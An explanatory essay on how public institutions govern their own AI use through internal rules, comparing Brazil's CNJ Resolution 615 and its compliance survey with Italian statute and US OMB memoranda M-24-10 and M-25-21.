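# Self-issued internal rules as a way for public institutions to govern their own AI

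## What is a self-issued internal rule, and how does it differ from a statute?

A self-issued internal rule on artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that a public institution, or the body heading its branch of government, adopts without a new vote of the legislature. Courts, ministries and central banks write such rules as resolutions, memoranda, directives and guidance. The rules typically specify which AI tools staff may use, how much testing a system needs before anyone relies on it, and who must check its output. A statute is a law that a legislature passes and that the institutions it governs cannot repeal on their own.

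A court clerk in Brazil who uses a chatbot to summarise case files for a judge works under the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). The CNJ, or National Council of Justice, oversees the administration of every Brazilian court except the Supreme Federal Court. Its members approved the resolution in February 2025, after a three-day public hearing the previous September, and no legislator voted on it. The council can also change the text alone, as it did in the CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), which altered the membership of its AI committee. Online voting closed on 20 March, and the change took effect on publication. If the clerk breaks the rules, her own court can discipline her, and the council, as the higher authority, can intervene. Outsiders have less power, but where there are signs that a system violates fundamental rights, the bar association,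 public prosecutors and certain other bodies may read the court's impact assessments and petition the committee to consider an audit.

An Italian clerk doing the same work is bound by a statute, Law 132 of 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Both chambers of parliament approved it, and neither the courts nor the justice ministry can amend it alone. *Italy's Comprehensive New AI Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says that AI may support the administration and logistics of the courts, but only the judge may interpret the law, assess the facts and adopt a decision. As in Brazil, the clerk's employer can discipline her. But a litigant who suspects that a chatbot did the judge's work can also argue on appeal that the judgment broke a law, one that the appeal judges did not write and cannot change. A Brazilian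 litigant can appeal as well, though the resolution alone gives her less certain grounds. *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário* (Spohr and Fontanela, 2025) examines whether the resolution violates the principle of legality by regulating generative AI in the courts.

The contrast is not sharp in practice. Much of the Italian statute leaves the detail to the executive (the health minister, for example, had 120 days to issue a decree on personal data in research), and under Article 3 it creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the European Union's AI Act. Two days before the law took effect, Italy's High Council of the Judiciary (CSM) adopted its own recommendations, *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025). The Italian clerk therefore has a statute, a European regulation and the council's guidance to follow.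 The statute has not made her position especially clear either. Galgani (2026), in *Il legislatore italiano dinanzi all’IA nel cd. “dominio Giustizia”*, finds deep uncertainty about how to interpret and apply it.

### The ladder of instruments

Statutes and council resolutions are two of several kinds of instrument, which differ in who can undo them and whether a court will enforce them. The table follows American usage because the scholarship on internal rules is richest there.

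| Instrument | Who issues it | Who can undo it | Usual legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature; in many countries a court can strike it down | Binds the institution and outsiders; courts enforce it |
| Regulation made under a statute | An agency or minister, within powers the statute grants | The issuer, through a new rule-making procedure; the legislature | Binds the issuer and outsiders while it stands; courts enforce it |
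| Executive order | The head of the executive | The same person or a successor; the legislature | Binds agencies through the chain of command; courts generally do not enforce it |
| Memorandum or directive | A central office or the head of an institution | The issuer or its superior | Binds subordinates through the chain of command; courts enforce it only sometimes |
| Guidance | Any of these bodies | The issuer | Advises; an official who departs from it may have to explain why |

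A CNJ resolution does not fit any one row. It has numbered articles like a regulation and binds courts like a directive, but the council issues it under its own powers over the judiciary.

In the United States, the lower rungs are harder to tell apart because an agency must follow its own rules for as long as they remain in force. *Agency Self-Regulation* (Magill 2009) calls this the Accardi principle, after a 1954 Supreme Court case. The Attorney General had issued regulations giving an appeals board discretion over certain deportation decisions, and the Court held that he could not then dictate the board's decisions. Courts reliably apply the principle to regulations that carry the force of law. It is hard to predict whether they will apply it to memoranda, manuals and policy statements, because judges ask whether the document is "binding" and have no settled test for that.

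This uncertainty affects how officials write internal rules. Metzger and Stack (2017), in *Internal Administrative Law*, note that the more mandatory an agency makes an internal rule sound, the more it invites judges to review its conduct. Agencies therefore have a reason to keep such rules general and to deny that the rules constrain anyone. Soft wording in an AI policy may be a legal precaution, and staff may still treat the policy as an order.

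Metzger and Stack argue that internal rules should count as law even where no court enforces them. Subordinates treat a superior's instruction as a reason that normally overrides their own view, and a rule has as much authority as its issuer has over the people it addresses. Its force therefore weakens towards the top of the hierarchy. It binds junior officials fully, but agency heads sometimes depart from established policy, and Metzger and Stack find it hardest to say how far a president is bound. So an internal rule on AI may restrain careless clerks effectively but do little to restrain the leaders who adopted it.

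An internal rule can have a large effect despite its low legal rank. In 2014 the US Secretary of Homeland Security issued memoranda to his own immigration units setting out who could apply for relief from deportation, and an estimated five million people stood to qualify. Two federal courts held that the department had skipped procedures required by the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on agency conduct.

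### Who rules whom

The phrase "governing its own AI" covers three relationships between the author of a rule and the people bound by it, and evidence about one often does not apply to another.

In the simplest case, a public body makes rules for itself. Magill reserves the term "self-regulation" for an agency limiting its own discretion when no statute, court order or presidential command requires it to. One of her examples is the manual for US federal prosecutors, which restricts when they can prosecute someone for conduct that a state has already prosecuted, even though the Constitution would allow a second case. Similarly, a court might forbid its clerks to paste sealed files into a public chatbot, and it could lift the ban whenever it liked.

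A central body may instead make rules for other institutions in its own branch. The CNJ does this for courts, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does it for federal agencies through memoranda. An agency that writes an AI policy because OMB told it to is not regulating itself in Magill's sense. Metzger and Stack's wider category includes both self-imposed rules and those imposed by a central body, since neither Congress nor the courts help write them.

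The degree of separation between the central body and the institutions under it matters. Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age*, reserve the word "regulation" for cases where one organisation tries to shape another's behaviour, has an official mandate to do so, and stands at arm's length from it. An arm's-length overseer cannot give day-to-day orders or reassign the other body's staff, so it has to set general standards, monitor whether they are followed, and try to correct departures. The CNJ comes fairly close to this model because courts rate the risk of their own AI systems and the council's committee can overrule the rating. OMB is closer to a chain of command because it works for a president who can dismiss the heads of most agencies.

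Hood, James and colleagues (1998), in *Regulation Inside Government*, found that oversight of this sort in the United Kingdom was comparable in scale to the regulation of business, and that it had grown sharply over two decades while public organisations in general shrank. A book of the same name (1999), which came out of a two-year study of British government, covers four means of control: formal oversight, competition, mutuality (colleagues checking one another) and contrived randomness (such as unannounced inspections or unpredictable postings). It concludes that public managers used none of the four to its full potential. A written AI policy with no other controls around it would make little use of the methods already available.

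As supervisors, many central banks issue model risk guidance on how commercial banks should build, test and oversee their quantitative models. This is ordinary business regulation because it applies to outside firms. A central bank also runs its own models, but the guidance doesn't cover those unless the bank chooses to adopt the same standard for itself. Commercial banks' compliance is therefore weak evidence of how the central bank governs its own models.

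### Why an institution would bind itself

The most obvious reason for an institution to give up some of its discretion is to control its subordinates. An agency's leaders cannot make every decision, and the staff who make the rest have other incentives and often better information. American administrative law judges received 391,108 new cases in 1982–83, according to a figure Magill cites. The Social Security Administration dealt with this problem by adopting "grid" regulations, which replaced the question of whether a claimant was disabled with a series of more objective questions. A ministry whose staff all have access to a chatbot faces a similar problem, and a rule on permitted uses is the easiest way for its leaders to get consistent behaviour.

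A subtler motive is credibility. An institution may want outsiders to rely on its promises, such as a promise that no machine will decide their case, but they have little reason to rely on a promise it can drop at will. Magill argues that a commitment becomes believable when a third party can enforce it, and that the Accardi principle gives courts that role. An agency that puts its promise into a full regulation opts in to that enforcement. The agency can still repeal the regulation if it can give a court a reasoned explanation, and Congress or the president can override it. A regulation therefore makes a promise harder to drop, but promises made on the lower rungs of the ladder are much easier to abandon.

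Self-issued rules can also help an institution's units coordinate. Information and reputation benefit every unit, so no single unit has enough reason to produce them. Magill notes that American agencies have set up advisory committees and held hearings that no statute required, partly to provide these shared goods. The same logic applies in Brazil, where the CNJ tells courts to prioritize developing AI tools jointly and to share code and data. Without a central rule, each court would be tempted to wait for another to do the work.

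The motive critics are most likely to suspect, and the hardest to document, is the wish to forestall legislation. Magill does not list this motive, but she does argue that a rule protects an agency from the politicians of the day, because an official under pressure to make an exception can reply that she is legally obliged to follow the agency's own regulation. That protection lasts until the politicians care enough to change the regulation or pass a statute. An institution might similarly adopt an AI rule so that it can tell legislators the problem is in hand. But it might also adopt one simply because there is no legislation. Metzger and Stack trace the American turn to internal administration in good part to legislative gridlock, and Brazil had no general AI statute when the CNJ acted. The two motives are hard to tell apart until a bill arrives, when an institution that wants to prevent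 legislation has reason to resist it.

Magill also describes entrenchment, which has less to do with restraint. Officials can write a rule to bind their successors, for instance by requiring so many offices to approve a change that the current policy stays in place by default. Outsiders find this hard to spot because a rule about who must approve a change doesn't look like a policy choice.

### Enforceability, capture and speed

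These motives conflict, so an institution's reasons for adopting a rule do not show whether the rule works. Three tests allow a fair comparison with statute if they are applied to the statute too, because an unenforced law should not be presumed better than an internal rule.

Enforceability concerns whether anyone can compel compliance or impose consequences for a breach, and who can do so. Magill describes a range from a reprimand inside the agency to a court invalidating the agency's decision. There is an old argument that internal rules will tend to sit at the weak end. Hood and Scott report that the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal held in 1977 that government regulates itself less effectively than it regulates business, because overseers of public bodies mostly cannot prosecute them. Hood and Scott considered this a hypothesis that needed proper testing, since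 some overseers of government can prosecute and some regulators of business cannot.

The most informative evidence about internal rules is what follows a known breach. It would count in their favour if a body outside the offending unit found the breach, and the unit then withdrew the AI system, lost money or had a decision overturned. It would count against them if deadlines passed and required documents never appeared, with no consequence for anyone. A record without sanctions proves little by itself, because it is equally consistent with perfect obedience and total neglect.

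Capture is the bending of a rule toward the interests of those it should restrain, whether these are the institution, its political leaders or its suppliers. The term comes from the study of business regulation, but Hood and Scott see no reason in principle why government should be exempt from capture. They also draw on the sociologist Donald Black's idea of relational distance, which holds that the closer overseers are to the overseen, socially or professionally, the more informal and sympathetic their treatment will be. This puts internal rules at a disadvantage because the author often shares a profession, and sometimes an employer, with the people under the rule, though insiders also know better where to look for problems.

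Evidence of capture would include exemptions that fit the systems an institution's leaders most want, or requirements that only one supplier's product can meet. A rule that stopped a project the institution's own leaders had backed would be good evidence against capture. Legislators also have suppliers and political leaders to please, so internal rules have to be compared with the statutes legislators actually pass.

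Speed is the time between a change in what AI systems can do, or in how staff use them, and a rule revision that deals with it. The CNJ's amendment of March 2026 shows how little procedure an internal change can need, but it concerned the membership of a committee, and even a quick procedure may not be used in time. Internal rules would do well on speed if they were regularly revised sooner than the corresponding statutes, and badly if they stayed the same while staff moved on to tools that nobody had considered when the rules were written.

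The cause of a revision matters as much as its date. In January 2007 President George W. Bush issued an order that required agencies to seek public comment on guidance documents. President Barack Obama revoked it in January 2009, within days of taking office, although nothing about guidance documents had changed in the meantime. If AI rules change mainly when leaders do, the speed of revision is a sign of instability and should not count as adaptation.

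## What does Brazil's judicial council require of courts, and do courts comply?

Brazil is a useful first case because the CNJ has asked its courts whether they follow its rules on AI and has published the answers, many of them unflattering. In the preamble to Resolution 615, the CNJ relies on its president's legal and internal powers and on a decision of its full membership, without citing article 103-B of the Constitution, under which the council exists. Most of the resolution's provisions are orders. Courts must rate, register and monitor their AI systems, but they may build whatever suits local needs as long as they meet the resolution's standards for auditing, monitoring and transparency. Some of the orders repeat duties that courts already have by statute, notably under the 2018 data protection law, so a court that mishandles personal data may breach both the resolution and the law.

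The resolution replaced one from 2020, which the council had written mainly for case-management software. The regional newspaper Tribuna de Minas notes that the council did not foresee in 2020 that AI would draft judicial decisions, which is now one of the most common things courts want from it.

### Before a court can use a tool

Article 10 bars courts from using four kinds of AI system. The first produces results that people cannot review and change. The second assesses someone's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as a basis for rulings, or builds personal profiles as a basis for decisions in labour cases. The third ranks people by conduct, social situation or character to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible. The fourth reads emotions from biometric data. If a tool starts doing any of these things after its launch, the court must shut it down and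 record the reasons in Sinapses, the judicial council's national platform for court AI.

A drafting tool passes this test if the judge can edit the draft. The court must then rate the tool as either high or low risk, usually during testing. The National Artificial Intelligence Committee of the Judiciary, which the resolution created to supervise its application, sets the criteria. The committee can overrule a rating but must respect the courts' autonomy as far as possible.

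An annex lists five high-risk uses and eight low-risk ones. The high-risk uses are profiling people's behaviour, weighing evidence, deciding whether facts amount to a crime, reaching conclusive judgments on how the law applies to particular facts, and monitoring people through face recognition or other biometrics. The low-risk uses include much of a court office's daily work, such as sorting and summarising documents, finding precedents, transcribing recordings and producing text for a judge to revise.

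A high-risk rating means much more work for the court. For a low-risk tool, the court enters a short description in Sinapses before using the tool and reviews it periodically afterwards. It must register a high-risk tool before development begins. Before launch, it must choose representative data, keep automatic operating logs, explain in plain language how the system works and take measures against discriminatory bias. Several of these duties apply only where technically possible.

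A high-risk tool also needs an impact assessment under Article 14. The assessment is continuous and includes regular audits, periodic reviews and corrections where necessary. Where possible, the public should be able to take part, and representatives of the bar association, the prosecutors and the public defenders should be able to follow the work and read the reports. The court must publish the conclusions on Sinapses.

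Registration is meant to make AI use across the courts visible. The council must publish a list of the courts' AI applications on its website, with a plain description and risk rating for each. A court may withhold source code and databases if a licence restricts sharing, but it must still name the models, versions and suppliers it uses.

### The line between drafting and deciding

Two items in the annex determine whether the drafting tool is high or low risk. Item BR4 (for *baixo risco*, low risk) covers text that helps a judge write a ruling, as long as the judge supervises the work, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on preliminary issues and the merits. Item AR4 (*alto risco*, high risk) covers conclusive judgments about how a rule or precedent applies to specific facts, including the amount of any damages.

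Suppose a passenger sues an airline over a cancelled flight. If the judge reads the file, decides that the airline is liable for a certain sum and asks the tool to write up her decision, her use of the tool is within BR4. If she asks the tool to read the file and draft a suitable ruling, the tool has to work out whether the airline is liable and how much it owes, which looks like AR4. She might get the same text in both cases, and she would read and sign it in both, so the difference is whether she reached a conclusion before the tool proposed one.

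A court rates a tool before it goes into regular use, but this difference depends on how judges word each prompt, which the court can't know in advance. The annex makes the distinction even harder to draw, because it treats a task that only prepares for a high-risk activity as low risk (BR5). A tool that proposes a sum for the passenger is therefore high risk, while one that gives the judge a statistical report on awards in similar cases is low risk (BR3), even if she then copies the average.

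Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the councillor who supervised the rule, told the public that "no one will be judged by a robot", as Tribuna de Minas reported. Whether that holds depends on how carefully judges review what they sign. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court in 2025 expecting to use AI to cope with its many repetitive cases. He and his staff built a workflow around it, and he says he has always insisted that they check everything. Under BR4, this checking keeps drafting in the low-risk category. The entry in Sinapses would look the same if another judge's team checked much less.

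Some critics think the resolution focuses on the wrong stage of judging. Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?*, argue that it still does not control decisive stages. The annex gives this view some support. It classifies summarizing case files and searching for precedents as low risk so long as a person supervises the work and makes the final assessment, even though a summary shapes what the judge knows about the dispute and a search shapes what she thinks the law is.

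Courts also have a practical reason to rate drafting tools as low risk. Articles 19 and 20 bar them from using private or external language models for any high-risk purpose. A court that rated a drafting tool built on a commercial model as high risk would have to find another model, even if it completed an impact assessment. That would affect many courts. In the CNJ's survey of 51 courts, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), 24 reported using Google's Gemini and 21 OpenAI's GPT.

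### Chatbots and disclosure

Article 19 lets judges and staff use general-purpose chatbots, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no AI tool tailored to judicial work, they may take out a private subscription. They must then complete training, and the judge must check the output and remains fully responsible for the decision. The supplier may not train its models on what they type without express authorisation. Judges and staff may not enter sealed or confidential material unless it is anonymised first or protected by technical safeguards. A judge who uses a private subscription must tell her court, which passes the information on to the national committee.

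The parties to a case have a weaker claim to know about the use of AI. Under Article 19, a judge who drafts a ruling with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must automatically log the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Rio de Janeiro's school for judges has adopted the same reading in a manual for the profession. Queiroz (2026), in *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*, reports that, according to the manual, courts can use AI at almost every stage of preparing a decision without expressly informing the parties.

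The log is therefore important, though it appears only in a sub-paragraph. A litigant who suspects that a chatbot decided her case will often find nothing in the ruling to confirm it, and auditors have few other ways to learn how judges use AI. Without a log, the rule that a judge must verify and review each draft is very hard to enforce.

### After something goes wrong

A court must report an "adverse event" to the national committee within 72 hours of identifying it, with a description, the causes and the corrective measures. Article 42 defines adverse events as incidents that harm the system's operation, data security or the delivery of services. A data leak clearly qualifies. An invented precedent in a ruling probably does too, because it is a failure in the service the court provides, but the definition doesn't mention errors in judgments, so a court could read it as excluding them.

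The committee has limited means of responding. It can call for audits and set a deadline for a court to correct a fault, but its monitoring of breaches is "without a disciplinary nature" under Article 40 of the CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025, of March 11, 2025* (2025; English translation hosted by the Council of Europe). If it finds misuse, it may refer the matter to the body with power to act. The resolution sets no penalty for a court that fails to register a system or keep a log. The penalties it mentions are contractual ones for technology companies that disobey Brazilian law or court decisions. The council may also give public recognition, prizes or priority in funding to courts that develop AI together.

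Monteiro and Lins, in *Governança algorítmica no Judiciário*, criticise the resolution for gaps of this kind and its lack of robust, binding technical structures. Such structures would help with the log, because compliance would not depend on anyone's diligence if every court's drafting software recorded AI use automatically. The resolution leaves each court to build that function itself.

### What the courts reported

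The CNJ sent courts two questionnaires. Between 6 and 18 November 2025, 51 of the 57 state, federal and labour courts that the council set out to cover answered the general one. The other asked about individual projects, and its results are in the CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional*, which covers 157 projects in 43 courts. The table lists the answers next to the duties they concern.

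| Duty | What courts reported |
|---|---|
| Register AI systems in Sinapses | 51 projects registered; 42 due for registration soon; 21 with no intention to register; 24 "incompatible" or not applicable; 19 without a recorded answer |
| Rate each system's risk | 108 low; 6 high; 1 "medium"; 40 not yet rated; 2 unknown |
| Comply with the resolution overall | 56 projects fully compliant; 40 adapting; 61 not assessed |
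| Assess the impact of high-risk systems | 2 projects with an impact assessment |
| Publish reports on AI systems | Performance reports public for 13 projects, internal for 53, in preparation for 21, absent for 70 |
| Log generative AI in rulings automatically | 16 courts do; 13 do not; 4 are building a log; 18 answered "not applicable" |
| Write internal guidelines | 30 of the 51 courts rely on the resolution and have no rules of their own |

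About a third of the 157 projects were in the register. Courts described 92 of the 157 as finished and in regular use. Even if every registered project were among those 92, 41 systems would still have been in use without a confirmed registration.

Some of this is excusable given the timing. The CNJ published the resolution in the official gazette of 14 March 2025. It took effect 120 days later, and courts had twelve months from publication to bring existing projects into line. The survey took place about four months before that deadline, so a court that answered "adapting" was doing what the resolution allowed. Many of the 61 projects that nobody had yet assessed were also still within the time allowed.

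Courts' failure to register projects is harder to excuse, because the 2020 resolution already expected them to put their AI models in Sinapses and they had had about five years to get used to doing so. The transition period also doesn't excuse the 21 projects that courts did not intend to register at all. It covers only projects that already existed, and courts began 67 of the 157 in 2025. Any that they started after the new resolution took effect had no obvious claim to extra time.

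Only high-risk systems need an impact assessment, so the two assessments should be compared with the six projects that courts rated as high risk. Comparing them with all 157 projects makes compliance look worse than it is. Even two out of six would be poor, though, and the survey does not show whether the two assessments were for high-risk projects. It is also unclear how many assessments courts had to do, because they had not rated 40 of the projects.

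Of the rated projects, 94% were rated low risk. This may well be right, since the annex puts most office tasks in that category. But courts also reported that 56 projects generate text such as draft orders and rulings, the kind of tool closest to the line between BR4 and AR4. The courts chose the ratings themselves, and the survey did not check them. One project had a "medium" rating, which does not exist under the resolution, so either the court or whoever wrote the questionnaire had misunderstood the scheme.

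Self-reporting makes the other answers less reliable too, and could distort them in either direction. IT staff, who filled in 78% of the general questionnaires, know which systems the court has installed but may know little about how judges use chatbots at home. They also had some reason to present their own projects as compliant.

The council's own reports contain errors. The summary of the project survey dates the start of all 157 projects to 2024 and 2025, but a later table gives 128 for those two years. The errors do not change the overall findings, but they suggest that the council did not know its own data well.

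### Missing logs and personal accounts

The national committee discussed the results on 5 December 2025. Its minutes, the CNJ's *Ata n. 2429823* (2025), report 55 registered projects, compared with 51 in the survey. They describe the courts' engagement with Sinapses as low, and record that 28% of respondents had no automatic log of AI use in rulings and another 23% kept no specific record. These percentages differ slightly from the published survey, in which a quarter of courts had no log.

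In the survey, 18 courts said the question about automatic logs did not apply to them because they had no generative AI. Of the other 33, only 16, fewer than half, kept one. The 18 exclusions are doubtful, because a court may have no generative AI project of its own while its judges draft rulings with private subscriptions, and the duty to log applies to those rulings too.

According to the committee's minutes, 20% of respondents relied on personal AI accounts, free or paid; the figure in the published survey is 23.5%. Article 19 permits private subscriptions where a court has no suitable tool, so this use is not in itself a breach. But the court's systems do not normally record what a judge types into her own account, so the court depends on her to report it. In the same survey, 45% of courts had no formal guidance on personal use of generative AI. A judge in one of those courts could easily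 break the rules on sealed files or reporting without knowing they existed.

Courts reported that 75 of the 157 projects handle sealed or confidential data at least occasionally. Many of these projects may comply with the rules, since courts run 104 of the 157 on their own servers and the tightest restrictions apply to outside models. However, only 11 of the 51 courts said they anonymise confidential data at the source. Another ten said they use specific technical protections, which the resolution accepts as an alternative.

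### How the council responded

In response to poor registration, the committee discussed redesigning the register. "Sinapses 2.0" would hold information on the systems courts build, buy or share, and on how each court governs its AI. Courts would update their entries continuously, which would make annual surveys unnecessary. The project already had a technical team and a budget, and the committee scheduled a meeting for 12 December to consider it. The minutes record no deadline for any court to make corrections and no referral to a disciplinary body.

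This was a sensible response to part of the problem. The resolution describes Sinapses as a place to store, train, test and distribute AI models, which suits a court that builds its own classifier. A court that buys access to Gemini has no model to deposit, and its staff might reasonably conclude that the platform is not for them. That could explain some of the 24 projects that courts marked as incompatible or not applicable, but not the 21 others that courts had no plans to register. A better form will not by itself persuade a court that expects no consequences for leaving it blank.

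The committee's restraint is also easier to defend in December 2025, while the transition period is still running, than it would be after March 2026. In 2026 the council (CNJ) issued the *Regimento Interno do Comitê Nacional de Inteligência Artificial do Judiciário*, which sets internal procedures for the committee. The November survey cannot show whether courts met the deadline.

The survey also shows little sign that the resolution held back any project. Courts reported only one discontinued system, a prototype at Rio de Janeiro's state court. It had worked, and the court's own AI committee had approved it, but the court decided to fold its function into another tool. Adoption meanwhile sped up. Courts started 13 of the surveyed projects in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 67 in 2025, and the committee's minutes note strong growth after the resolution appeared. Clear permission to use generative AI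 may have encouraged courts more than the accompanying duties deterred them.

*O uso da inteligência artificial pelos tribunais e juízes brasileiros* (Cardoso, 2026) discusses a CNJ survey which found that about half of judges and court staff had used generative AI by 2024. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports that use among judges has since risen sharply, and that only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it. Judges may choose whether to mention AI in a ruling, so this figure does not show that they are breaking the resolution. But because voluntary disclosure adds so little, oversight depends heavily on logs, which many courts did not have.

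Mistakes sometimes come to light anyway. O Tempo's *Despacho em SC usa IA com comandos antes de decisão judicial* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a court in Santa Catarina published an order that still contained the instructions someone had given to the AI. Whoever signed the order had evidently not reviewed it as carefully as Article 19 requires. If someone had deleted the instructions, readers would probably have had no reason to suspect anything.

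## What must US federal agencies do under White House memoranda, and have they done it?

US federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply a set of safeguards to their riskiest AI, and they had to stop using any system that still lacked them. This rule is blunter than the one Brazilian courts face if they neglect their AI safeguards.

That duty comes from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. OMB, which was required by statute to issue such guidance, sent it to the heads of all executive departments and agencies on 3 April 2025. It replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 of March 2024. M-25-21 does not cover AI inside national security systems, and intelligence agencies need not apply its safeguards. OMB states in a footnote that the memorandum governs only agencies' own use of AI and creates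 no rights or obligations for the public, which gives people little basis to sue.

### Officers, boards and "high-impact" uses

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer. The agency head could choose someone who already ran IT or data if they had significant expertise in AI. The officer keeps the use-case inventory (a published list of the agency's AI uses), sets up a process for identifying risky uses, oversees compliance and alone can grant waivers. OMB expects the same officer to promote AI adoption and "champion" the agency's AI goals.

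The two dozen or so largest agencies also each had to convene a governance board within 90 days. The agency's deputy head chairs the board, the AI officer is vice-chair, and the members come from offices such as cybersecurity, budget, privacy and civil rights. M-25-21 gives the board a general coordinating role but assigns it no decisions about individual tools.

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to credit, jobs, housing or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. OMB also presumes fifteen categories of use to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, risk assessments of immigrants, hiring, and detecting fraud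 against government programmes.

Under M-25-21, whether a use is high-impact depends largely on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. An official's sign-off does not exempt a tool, but the more the official contributes, the easier it is to argue that the AI played only a minor part. Suppose an immigration officer reads a risk score alongside her interview notes. The score is a principal basis for her decisions if she nearly always follows it, but probably not if she gives it little weight, and nobody classifying the tool before launch can know which she will do. Brazilian courts have the same difficulty with drafting tools. Because OMB wrote "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", a decision can have several, but OMB set no threshold for how much the AI must contribute.

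### The minimum practices

Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to every high-impact use. They report on these practices in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* sets out the reporting form, which has nine fields on risk management. Agencies fill in these fields only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed.

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do | What it reports |
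|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | Whether testing has taken place |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and possible harms; obtain an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Whether the assessment is complete; whether the review has taken place; a description of potential impacts |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for adverse effects and for changes in the system or its context | Whether a process exists |
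| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output and act on it | Whether sufficient training exists |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe | Whether an appropriate fail-safe exists |
| Remedies | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Whether an appeal process exists |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | Which steps the agency has taken |

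The qualifiers allow an agency that offers no appeal to say that an appeal was not appropriate, and the memorandum does not require anyone outside the agency to agree.

### What OMB kept from 2024 and what it dropped

Most of this structure dates from OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or M-24-10, which included AI officers, boards, inventories, impact assessments, waivers and the duty to stop non-compliant uses. Its deadline was 1 December 2024, and by April 2026 agencies had been working on similar safeguards for two years.

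M-24-10 divided risky AI into two categories. "Safety-impacting" AI could affect, for example, human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. "Rights-impacting" AI served as a principal basis for decisions about a specific person or organisation, such as a refusal of benefits. Nine practices applied to both categories, and six more applied only to rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 merged the categories and applied the same seven practices to all risky AI. Formally, this extended the requirements for appeals and public feedback to safety-impacting systems.

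The merger removed several protections for individuals. M-24-10 required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, to let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable, and to test whether a system performed worse for some demographic groups. M-25-21 contains none of these duties, though an impact assessment must still cover effects on civil rights and plans to mitigate unlawful discrimination. Losing notice also weakens the remaining right of appeal. A veteran whose claim fails may be able to ask for a human review, but she has less reason to ask if nobody tells her that software helped decide the claim.

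OMB also gave up some control. Under M-24-10, an agency could miss the deadline for a particular use only if OMB granted an extension of up to a year. Only the agency's chief AI officer could decide that a use on the presumed list was not risky, and the officer had to base that decision on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make the decision and notify the AI officer in writing, and OMB can ask to see the decision.

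OMB's M-25-21 narrowed the presumption that certain listed uses of AI are risky. The 2024 definitions already covered AI that was the "principal basis" for a decision, but the lists of presumed uses had broader wording, so a tool that significantly influenced a listed decision was risky by default until the AI officer found otherwise. M-25-21 applies the "principal basis" test to the presumption as well. An official can now reason that a tool was never on the list because a human makes the real decision, which makes the presumption much weaker. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes the change more simply, as a move from AI that could "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI that is the principal basis for them.

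### One tool's path through an agency

An agency that lends to small businesses might want to buy software that flags loans as possibly fraudulent. The fraud team would describe the software to the chief AI officer, who would enter it in the agency's inventory of AI uses. OMB requires an entry as soon as an agency starts to develop or acquire a tool, and tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. The agency sends the inventory to OMB and publishes a version of it. It can withhold information that disclosure law protects, but not to avoid embarrassment.

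Someone then has to classify the tool. Fraud detection is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. If the team's managers believe that human investigators make the real decisions, an official can record that view and notify the AI officer, who can overrule it at any time. OMB does not say how senior this official must be, or require someone from outside the team that wants the tool. In a real case, managers at the Small Business Administration said that a pilot to detect pandemic loan fraud was not high-impact, but the agency's inspector general disagreed, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), an article on the federal technology news site FedScoop.

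The agency can try the software in a pilot before completing all the paperwork. A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the AI officer certifies it and it is limited in scale and duration, though M-25-21 sets no maximum length. The agency must let people opt in or out when possible, though this is unlikely to be possible in a search for fraud. It should still apply the minimum practices where practicable.

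Before full deployment, the agency must test the software. If the supplier won't release its code or data, staff can query the software and examine the answers, or give the supplier test data and look at the results. The agency also writes the impact assessment. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the tool then identifies gaps. The reviewer's comments go into the file and to the person who will accept the risk, but the reviewer cannot block the launch.

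That person signs for the agency. OMB wants trained officials to accept risk "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages agencies to choose those who are accountable for what the tool is meant to achieve. In this case, that would probably be the manager of the fraud programme. She knows well what a wrongly flagged loan does to a borrower, but she also has a backlog of suspicious loans and a strong interest in getting the software running.

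If the agency cannot meet one of the practices, the AI officer can waive it for this tool. M-25-21 requires the officer to assess the risks first and then explain in writing why applying the practice would weaken the overall protection of people's safety or rights, or would obstruct essential work too severely. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days, but does not need OMB's approval. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it.

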